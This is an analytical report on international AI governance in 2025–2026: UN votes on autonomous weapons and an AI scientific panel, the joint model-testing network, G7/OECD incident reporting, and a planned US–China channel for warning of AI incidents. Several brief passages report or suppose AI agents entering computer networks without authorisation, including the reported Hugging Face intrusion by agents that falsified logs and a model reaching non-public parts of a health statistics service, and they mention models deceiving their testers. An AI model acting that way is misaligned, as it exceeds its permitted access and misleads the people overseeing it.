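The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, took up the same question on 29 October, two weeks before the first blocked meeting. It voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

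The disagreement over autonomous weapons did not hold up the committee's other work that day, even though two governments in the minority each lost a vote. 日本時事新聞 reports that members also approved a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, with 178 votes in favor and only the United States against.

The vote also made positions clearer than the consensus talks did. In Geneva, an unnamed diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Diplomats told The Guardian that American delegates had looked for a compromise while Russia obstructed in bad faith. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text. Under a consensus rule, a government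 that dislikes a proposal can let another state block it and take the blame. The recorded vote in October showed that Washington opposed the call for negotiations.

The vote could not start negotiations. It made a request to a body in which Russia and the United States each had a veto, and that body rejected it three weeks later.

### What each procedure costs

The argument for consensus is that rules on weapons matter most if the states that build the weapons take part. Japan made this argument in a 2024 submission to the UN, and the abstentions and votes against in October support it. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave many of the most advanced autonomous weapons outside its limits.

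Working by consensus has also produced some agreement on substance. The experts' September report, which the review conference endorsed, calls for people to keep responsible command of these weapons, limit their targets and area of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. It also states that responsibility for using them cannot pass to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross noted that the experts could not agree on specific bans, including one that many states wanted on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

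But states do not have to join a protocol adopted by consensus. In May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties were members of its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then declined to sign, so its veto protected it from political pressure more than from any legal duty.

Supporters of a treaty may now pursue one outside the convention. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. A separate treaty would leave out the objectors, but it need not end work under the convention. States kept meeting under the convention's own mine protocol long after most of them had joined the stricter 1997 ban. The mine meeting that failed in 2026 was the protocol's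 28th annual conference.

The parties could also keep consensus for new obligations but settle agendas and speaking rights by majority vote. Members of the chemical weapons inspectorate outvoted objectors in a similar way when its budget stalled in 2018. Under the weapons convention, however, Russia would have to agree to the change. The written procedure that the parties used to confirm Uganda's nomination would not help either, because a single objection stops a proposal.

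States designing a new body for AI incidents or model tests could avoid this problem by agreeing on its rules before a dispute arises. Giving each subject its own meeting would not be enough. The conferences on mines and unexploded munitions had their own dates and agendas, and both failed because each needed every party's consent to begin. The new body's rules could keep the previous year's agenda and speaking arrangements in force until members agree to change them. Engineers could then start comparing test results even if one government objected to what an observer had said about a war.

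## United Nations votes on AI and joint work on testing, 2025–2026

No government can stop a UN General Assembly meeting by refusing to accept its agenda, which is how Russia stopped a meeting at the weapons convention. A majority can adopt a resolution, and a government that disagrees can only vote against it and explain why. The United States did both in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI. That November, 57 governments voted against a Russian text about the same panel, including many that had welcomed the panel.

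These disputes could have harmed separate work by government institutes, which were testing AI models together, and by the G7 and the OECD, which were developing ways to report AI incidents.

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration on AI | about 60 governments signed, the United States and Britain refused |
| 26 August 2025 | Creating a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | adopted without a vote |
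| 12 February 2026 | Appointing the panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| 24 November 2026 | Russian text on the panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 42 abstentions |

### From the Paris summit to the scientific panel

The Paris declaration called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable, and China was among the signatories. A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Britain did sign statements on sustainability and cyber security at the same summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

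The two governments' refusal to sign the Paris declaration is better read as a sign of what each already thought about international rules for AI, a year before the first divided UN vote on the panel. Neither government was outvoted in Paris, and the declaration was not binding.

The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, led to two new bodies on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, wanted the new bodies to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and welcomed the consensus among members.

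The United States could have forced a vote on the AI text that morning. It forced one on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports no American statement on the AI text. Within a month, in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

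The secretary-general, António Guterres, then chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly had to approve his list. The United States asked for a recorded vote. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

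The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. AP reported that she also complained about how Guterres had chosen the panel's members. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, since its members serve as individuals.

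Among supporters, Uruguay, for the Group of 77, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance and regretted the call for a vote. Britain said the panel would need public trust and asked its members to publish their rules for handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

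The appointment was divisive, but it placed very little burden on the United States. The panel reviews research and cannot restrict any company's models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the panel presented its first report in July 2026, its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A government that tolerates such a panel might react very differently to a binding limit on frontier models.

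### A Russian text that divided the panel's supporters

In November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, to approve a 13-point resolution. Its title expressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) describes the text as opposing the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calling for developing countries to have wider access to it. The resolution excluded military uses.

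The committee approved the text by 79 votes to 57. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47 and dates the vote to 25 November. Sputnik published its report shortly before midnight New York time on 24 November, so the vote must have taken place on 24 November.

Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to TASS. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy, said supporters wanted a digital future that a handful of states and corporations could not dictate.

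He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

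Some governments outside the West had doubts too. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

Proposals to widen access to AI can win broad support at the UN. In July 2024, 140 states supported a Chinese resolution with a similar aim, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Russia's sponsorship probably lost the 2026 text some Western votes because of the war in Ukraine, though the United States would have found the passage on monopolies hard to accept from any sponsor.

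This vote posed less risk to joint testing than the one in February. At least seven of the testing network's ten members objected to the Russian text: the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, France and the European Union. Neither Russia nor China belongs to the network. The February vote set the United States against several of its testing partners, so it is a better test of whether the dispute spread to joint testing.

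Governments also routinely lose votes in the Second Committee, and one that punished others for every defeat would have few partners left. At the meeting that approved the Russian text, members held recorded votes on 12 of 13 drafts. The United States opposed one on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports votes on nine more drafts in a batch announced on 24 November.

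The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian text in December. It rarely reverses a committee result, because the same 193 states sit in both.

### American policy before the panel vote

If losing the February vote made the United States less cooperative, its work with other governments should have declined afterward, especially with those that had voted for the panel. The United States may already have had a general policy against UN governance of AI, in which case it would have begun withdrawing from UN work earlier, and on other subjects too. Or it may have preferred to work with smaller groups of allies, in which case its cooperation with them would have grown.

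The United States had begun retreating from UN work before it opposed the AI panel. At the end of December 2025, UN members agreed to cut the organization's budget by about 15% and its staff by almost 19%. The American delegate welcomed a saving of $570 million for his country and wanted the UN to "get back to basics", according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. His colleague made much the same argument against the AI panel six weeks later.

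On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering US withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including 31 UN bodies. One of the 66 was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research much as the new panel reviews AI research. Having just left the climate panel, the US government was unlikely to welcome a similar one for AI, whoever its members were.

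Some American opposition predates the change of administration. In November 2024, under President Biden, only the United States and Israel voted against the Second Committee's annual text on trade, which passed 129 to 2 (United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*). In November 2026 the trade text passed 134 to 3, with Argentina joining them. Counting American no votes would therefore exaggerate how much the change of administration mattered.

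The Trump administration remained involved in parts of the UN. The meeting that appointed the AI panel also appointed an American, Paul Hanna, without a vote, to the unit that inspects UN bodies for waste and inefficiency. The January list did not include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency where governments and companies develop technical standards for AI.

The preference for allies was also selective. The memorandum ended American participation in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of mostly democratic governments that defends human rights on the internet. Meanwhile, a new American-led group, Pax Silica, grew to 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. The State Department had launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that several unnamed participants at a policy forum in July questioned what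 Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

### How the testing network changed

The American government convened the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and was its first chair. Most of the visible changes since then came before the panel vote.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore run the first joint test, on a Meta model |
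| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Mid-2025 | Members publish results of tests in ten languages and of AI agents |
| December 2025 | The network drops "safety" from its name, with Britain as coordinator |
| 12 February 2026 | The UN vote on the panel |
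| July 2026 | The network completes its first guidance document |

The American role had already shrunk in 2025. In February of that year, Reuters reported that the US delegation to the Paris summit would not include staff from the American institute. In the language tests, institutes translated prompts and checked whether two openly available models still refused harmful requests in languages other than English. The published papers on the language tests and on the tests of AI agents both list participants from all of the network's ten members except the United States.

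A change of government is the more likely explanation for the absence. The panel vote cannot explain it, because the absence began months earlier, and neither can a policy against UN governance of AI, because the network has never been part of the UN. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and tasked the renamed institute with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institutes' new names in Washington and London fit this emphasis on security and industry. But the British government otherwise kept its institute's international work going, so a new name did not necessarily mean less cooperation.

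The United States still wanted foreign partners. In September and October 2025 it signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that provided for its testing centre to work with theirs. These agreements are the clearest evidence that it preferred dealing with chosen allies, but they also made testing vulnerable to bargaining over other issues. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had suspended the British agreement because of trade disputes, including one over food rules. It is unclear whether the American and British centres stopped any work. If they did, the trade disputes harmed AI testing two months before the panel vote.

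In May 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, expanded its domestic work with agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A presidential order in June set up a separate, voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead that scheme, while the standards agency that houses CAISI is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect.

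This could affect foreign partners more than any UN vote has. The process for deciding which models the order covers is classified, and an official bound by secrecy rules may need permission to discuss a result with a colleague in Singapore. The cause would be domestic concern about security, which explains the change better than any of the three explanations based on international politics.

Allies have worried more visibly about access to models. Participants at the July forum said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance after the American government held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. These members had signed up to work more closely with Washington, so their concern had nothing to do with votes on the UN panel.

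After the February vote, the United States remained a member of the network, and the members finished their guidance on how to run tests, which is evidence against a dramatic break. But a country can remain a member without doing any work, and Britain and the others could have done most of the writing. The number of American staff who took part in joint tests before and after the vote would be a better measure, but no such count seems to be public.

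Meanwhile, China was building its own arrangements. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their testing methods and benchmarks. The same month, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the previous year. China made that proposal before the panel vote and was on the winning side of the vote, so resentment over the result cannot be the motive. But if the two groups develop incompatible tests, governments will find it harder to compare results.

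### American participation after the vote

Less than five months after the United States called the Global Dialogue an overreach, it sent an official to the first session in Geneva. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser on science and technology, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation.

There was no earlier session for comparison, so nobody can say whether the vote led the United States to send a lower-ranking delegation. Sending an adviser fits general American policy well, because it let the government hear what others wanted and put its own case without treating the UN as the place to make rules. Even a boycott would not have counted as spillover, because the Dialogue was one of the bodies the United States had objected to.

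American companies were more prominent than their government at another UN event that week. The ITU set up a commission on AI with about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it will not produce test results or incident reports. But it shows that companies, which hold most of the information an incident report would need, can keep working with a UN agency while the US government objects to the UN's role in AI.

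The governments' positions did not soften over the summer. At the Security Council in September, the American representative again opposed global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian outlet CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. The United States and China still agreed that month on a bilateral channel for AI incidents.

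The UN bodies may be easier to damage than the testing network. The panel's members have three-year terms, but the Dialogue is mandated for only one more session, in May 2027. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* notes that the Assembly may decide whether both continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The 2025 resolution also encourages voluntary contributions to pay for delegates from developing countries to attend. Several of the governments most able to contribute voted against the Russian text. If they gave less as a result, the delegates Zambia was worried about would be the first to miss the meeting.

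### Incident reporting in the G7 and the OECD

Work on AI incidents had begun well before the UN votes. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Under these definitions, an AI agent that disables a hospital's computers has caused an incident, while one that obtains the passwords but is stopped before causing harm has created a hazard. Without a shared distinction, a country that reported both events would appear to have more dangerous systems than a country that reported only the first.

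The OECD also supports the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Participating companies answer the same questions about how they identify and manage risks. Their answers describe general practice, so they are less sensitive than an account of a particular failure, but also less useful in an emergency.

The G7 updated this framework in May 2026, three months after the panel vote. The new version draws on more data sources, and people working on it are encouraging wider use of the OECD's incident categories. At the G7 leaders' summit in June, the United States discussed incident sharing, supply chains and AI infrastructure with the same allies that had opposed it at the UN.

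The leaders' published texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. This suggests some loss of political attention, but the February vote is an unlikely cause because G7 governments had updated the framework only a month before. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and may have had other priorities. Governments kept incident sharing on the agenda, but Tanner and colleagues did not report that the talks had produced an agreed system for exchanging reports.

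American policy against UN governance does not apply to the G7 or the OECD. A preference for allies better explains why the United States kept working in both. But both groups existed long before the Trump administration and were already the main places for this work, so the UN votes did not cause it to move there.

Some of the work inside the United States does not depend on federal diplomacy. California and New York have coordinated on how to define an AI incident because their laws require companies to report incidents. A company that must already describe a failure in these terms could send much the same description abroad. A president who resented a UN vote could not easily change state law, though he could discourage federal officials from passing reports to other governments.

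Definitions can also spread between countries that do not belong to the same group. Participants in the July forum noted that Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in international safety reports, and that these categories are shaping how China tracks incidents. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it can use similar categories because the reports are public and using them does not require it to disclose its own failures.

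### Which subjects rivals can safely share

A government may withhold technical work because it is angry about a vote, but also because it fears that sharing the work would help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) argue that this risk depends heavily on the subject. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding malicious code in shared software.

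They conclude that verification and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. Verification covers ways to check that another party is keeping an agreement about AI, while shared protocols include common procedures for managing a risk. A government can publish a procedure for recording a test without revealing how to build a better model. Verification needs more care because an inspector might learn about a data centre or a model while checking it. But it reduces how much the two sides have to trust each other, so it is most valuable when relations are bad.

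Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. Suppose an institute has 200 tasks that test whether a model can break into computer networks. Another government could use them to find dangerous models, but a developer could also use them to train a model to get better at breaking in. The results are also sensitive, because they reveal what a rival's model can and cannot do. The institute could reduce the danger by sharing its scoring method and a few harmless examples while keeping the real tasks secret, but the other side would then have to take some of its results on trust.

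An incident report can contain both a warning that is safe to share and technical details that are not. It could therefore have a short public part and a technical part for institutes that already have an agreement to protect it.

This analysis also helps explain the testing network's record. The network's guidance is about procedure, and its language tests used models that anyone could download. Members could continue this work during a dispute with little risk to their own security, so its survival is weaker evidence that more sensitive exchanges would also survive.

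Joint work that carries little technical risk can still be cancelled for political reasons. A minister who wants to show displeasure after losing a vote may prefer to cancel harmless work because the country would lose little by ending it. Cooperation on common procedures would be safer if institutes needed them for their daily work. For example, an institute that relied on a partner's test software would have to replace it before evaluating the next model.

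## The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create their first line for exchanging warnings about AI incidents, although they had just argued over AI governance at the Security Council. The agreement is some evidence that a dispute over governance need not stop cooperation on incidents. But the two countries have so far only agreed to create the line, and they have let similar arrangements lapse before.

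### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, California, and authorised talks on the dangers of AI. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The delegation soon turned to export controls, the American rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Chinese had some reason to connect AI safety with export controls, because the Americans were asking them to worry about models that those controls made harder for China to build.

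The two presidents nevertheless agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The AI talks then lapsed for more than a year, apparently because the American government had changed.

Interest in an emergency channel returned in spring 2026 after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. American and Chinese officials quietly discussed one before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Soon after the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

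The proposal for a channel became more specific in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after talks in New York with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later.

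### What the governments have agreed

According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the White House, except that the American text uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

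In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But China's public summary did not mention testing (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), so the exchange may be only an American hope.

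| Question about the channel | Public answer by 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | prompt warning of serious AI incidents |
| Which incidents count? | no definition |
| Which offices send and receive warnings? | no announcement |
| What must a warning contain? | no announcement |
| What should the recipient do? | no announcement |
| Has either side used it? | no report of use |

Bessent was still describing the channel as something the governments were setting up, so it may not have been open by then.

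Specialists have suggested several triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely one would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command. The opinion piece that GCSP republished has a broader list, including stolen model weights, failed biological safeguards and deception that gets around safety measures.

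The broader list would give earlier warning, but it would also cover failures that never leave a company's computers. A government has more reason to hide those, because the other side might never find out about them without a report, and a report could reveal something about the model.

Even with a narrow trigger, several things have to go right. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network during a test. The company has to notice and choose to tell the US government. An official has to judge the incident serious, reach the right office in Beijing and explain what the agent is doing before Chinese engineers conclude that the United States is attacking them. The GCSP piece suggests that companies report within about 72 hours, which would be far too slow if the agent were still inside the network. Triolo thinks both governments would first need to assign technical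 staff to the channel and require large AI companies to report serious incidents.

The recipient also has to believe the warning. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Calling the intrusion an accident might not be enough, since an attacker could say the same. Server addresses and activity logs would be more convincing, but the logs could be wrong, so an honest government could pass on a false account. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

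Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The governments had announced no separate date for that month's AI exchange, and it is unclear whether the leaders' meeting was meant to count as the exchange. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent was more specific about military uses, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three weeks earlier, the United States had voted against a UN call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States may object more to a UN process, or to a binding rule, than to the principle of human control. If so, a government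 that votes against a limit on frontier models at the UN might still privately accept a similar commitment from a rival.

### An agreement during a dispute

The United States and China agreed in September to set up the channel despite disagreeing over AI governance at the UN. This is encouraging, but neither had lost much there. The scientific panel that the United States opposed cannot restrict American companies. The two governments also split over Russia's text about the panel, but that vote came in November, after the agreement. It could only affect whether the channel gets built and used, and it is too early to tell whether it will.

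Shared alarm probably explains the channel better than either government's view of the UN does. In several earlier cases, a war may have reduced cooperation and made a vote look more harmful than it was. Here, a common cause could have the opposite effect, because frightening incidents may have increased cooperation enough to hide any damage from the governance dispute.

The timing supports this explanation. American officials regained interest after Mythos, though the two countries' positions at the UN had not changed. After that, Hugging Face was attacked and OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. KJZZ reports that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after growing technology outages in the United States, so he had domestic reasons to appear to be acting on AI risks.

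Asia Times (2026) reports another explanation from Chinese commentators, that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground to China, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. On that view, rivalry over governance helped produce the dialogue. But American officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May, before those partnerships.

Chips are a harder test of whether the two governments can keep AI safety separate from other disputes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still called for closer communication on AI safety when he met Trump, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*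 (2026). By contrast, the discussion in Geneva two years earlier had turned mostly to chips.

China may have kept the subjects apart because it wanted Trump to block further export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that Beijing needed to stop them and saw him as its best option. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and that the two countries' trade truce had a January deadline. If China is cooperating on AI to win Trump's goodwill, it could stop when that effort fails. A new president could also lose interest, as Trump's team did after Biden left office.

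### What China suspended over Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In response, China's foreign ministry announced on 5 August that China was cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending five kinds of civilian cooperation.

| Cooperation | China's action in August 2022 | Return |
|---|---|---|
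| Climate talks | suspended | leaders agreed to resume in November 2022 |
| Defence policy talks | cancelled | January 2024 |
| Drug enforcement | suspended | new working group met in January 2024 |
| Maritime safety talks between the two militaries | cancelled | April 2024 |
| Return of illegal migrants | suspended | by mid-2024 |
| Talks between regional military commanders | cancelled | video call in September 2024 |
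| Legal assistance in criminal cases | suspended | no clear date |
| Work against cross-border crime | suspended | no single date |

This is the clearest example among the cases of retaliation on separate matters. Climate change and drug smuggling had no direct connection with Pelosi's visit, and both countries had an interest in dealing with them. The suspensions show that China is willing to stop unrelated work when it considers a central interest to be at stake. But China was responding to a territorial dispute, and no international body had taken a decision, so the case does not show what a vote on AI governance would do.

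Most of the cooperation returned, and by November 2026 Xi was praising joint work on drugs, migrant returns and telephone fraud. The breaks lasted from about three months to more than two years, but the original dispute was not the only reason they lasted so long. In February 2023, just as relations were improving, the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed its territory, and contacts suffered again.

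The maritime safety talks are the most worrying precedent for an AI channel, because they were meant to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft. China cancelled them when tension around Taiwan, and therefore the danger of an accident, was unusually high. Chinese officials have long suspected that such arrangements make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. They could similarly come to suspect that an AI channel lets American companies take more risks with powerful models.

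A working hotline can also go unanswered, and the UN cyber contact directory has the same weakness. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart on the day the United States shot down the balloon. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post, Beijing also suspended a hotline after Pelosi's visit and agreed to restore it in November 2023, but the two sides rarely used it afterwards. They were still working on the problem in November 2026, when a new military group on crisis communication held its first meeting in Washington.

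China's next suspension, in July 2024, was much narrower. Its foreign ministry said it would hold off on another round of talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. Unlike most of the talks stopped in 2022, these have no clear resumption date. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin agreed in Shenzhen to continue discussing nuclear risks, but that alone does not restore regular talks between specialists.

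Some related cooperation continued during the 2024 suspension. That September, China gave the United States advance notice before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Two months later, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. China was evidently willing to warn of one launch and make one joint statement while refusing to discuss its nuclear forces more broadly.

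The next dispute over Taiwan could disrupt the AI channel. At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to avoid major disruptions to relations over the island. A large arms sale to Taiwan would probably endanger the channel more than a lost vote at the UN would, because China has suspended cooperation over such sales before.

### Missile warnings after New START

Warnings between Russia and the United States, for example, continued after their wider cooperation collapsed. The 2010 New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and provided for inspections, regular data exchanges, and notices about where missiles and launchers were. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

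Russia said it would still warn the United States before launching long-range ballistic missiles, as a separate 1988 agreement required. That agreement covers intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and landing area. In late March 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister seemed to say that all notices had stopped, but the foreign ministry soon clarified that launch warnings would continue.

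Like Russia, the United States continued its launch warnings but withheld treaty data about its forces. The data it stopped sending in response to the suspension included updates on the location of missiles and launchers.

In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Russia had warned it shortly beforehand through the two countries' nuclear risk centres, and the Kremlin said the warning came 30 minutes before the launch. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, so Russia seems to have decided that surprising the United States was too dangerous, even during a war in which it was arming Ukraine.

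New START's limits on nuclear weapons expired on 5 February 2026. The 1988 agreement to warn of launches stayed in force because it is separate, has no expiry date and requires a year's notice to leave. It is harder to tell whether both governments have sent every required notice in 2026, because neither publishes a full record.

### Which AI warnings might last

Launch warnings protect the country that sends them. If American radar operators see an unexplained Russian missile, they may think an attack has begun, and Russia could be harmed by the response. Russia therefore could not punish the United States by withholding a warning without making itself less safe. A country risks much less by cancelling a meeting on climate or arms control, because any harm to it is usually slow and uncertain.

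The warnings also require no new political decision. The agreement states what each side must report, and staff at a permanent centre can send the message even when their leaders refuse to speak to each other. The warnings reveal little, because the other country's satellites would probably detect the launch anyway. Wider talks need an agenda and a date, and a minister who wants to show anger can easily cancel them.

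If an American AI agent enters a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers may find it within hours and suspect an attack. The United States would then have a strong reason to explain quickly, even during a quarrel over Taiwan or a UN limit on AI. China would have the same reason if one of its agents entered an American network.

In other AI incidents, a developer might discover that someone has stolen a model's weights or that a model deceived its testers. The other country's satellites could detect a missile launch but neither of these events, and reporting either one would reveal a weakness. A missile test is also planned, whereas an AI developer may not know what has happened until well after the incident begins. A government angry about another dispute could keep such a failure secret with little immediate harm to itself.

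The channel would therefore be most likely to last if the two governments began with incidents that cross the border and that the other side might mistake for an attack. They could assign staff to send the first message at any hour without waiting for a minister's approval. It would also help to keep these warnings separate from the dialogue in which Bessent hopes to discuss testing. China could then suspend that dialogue in protest, as it has suspended others, without closing the emergency line.
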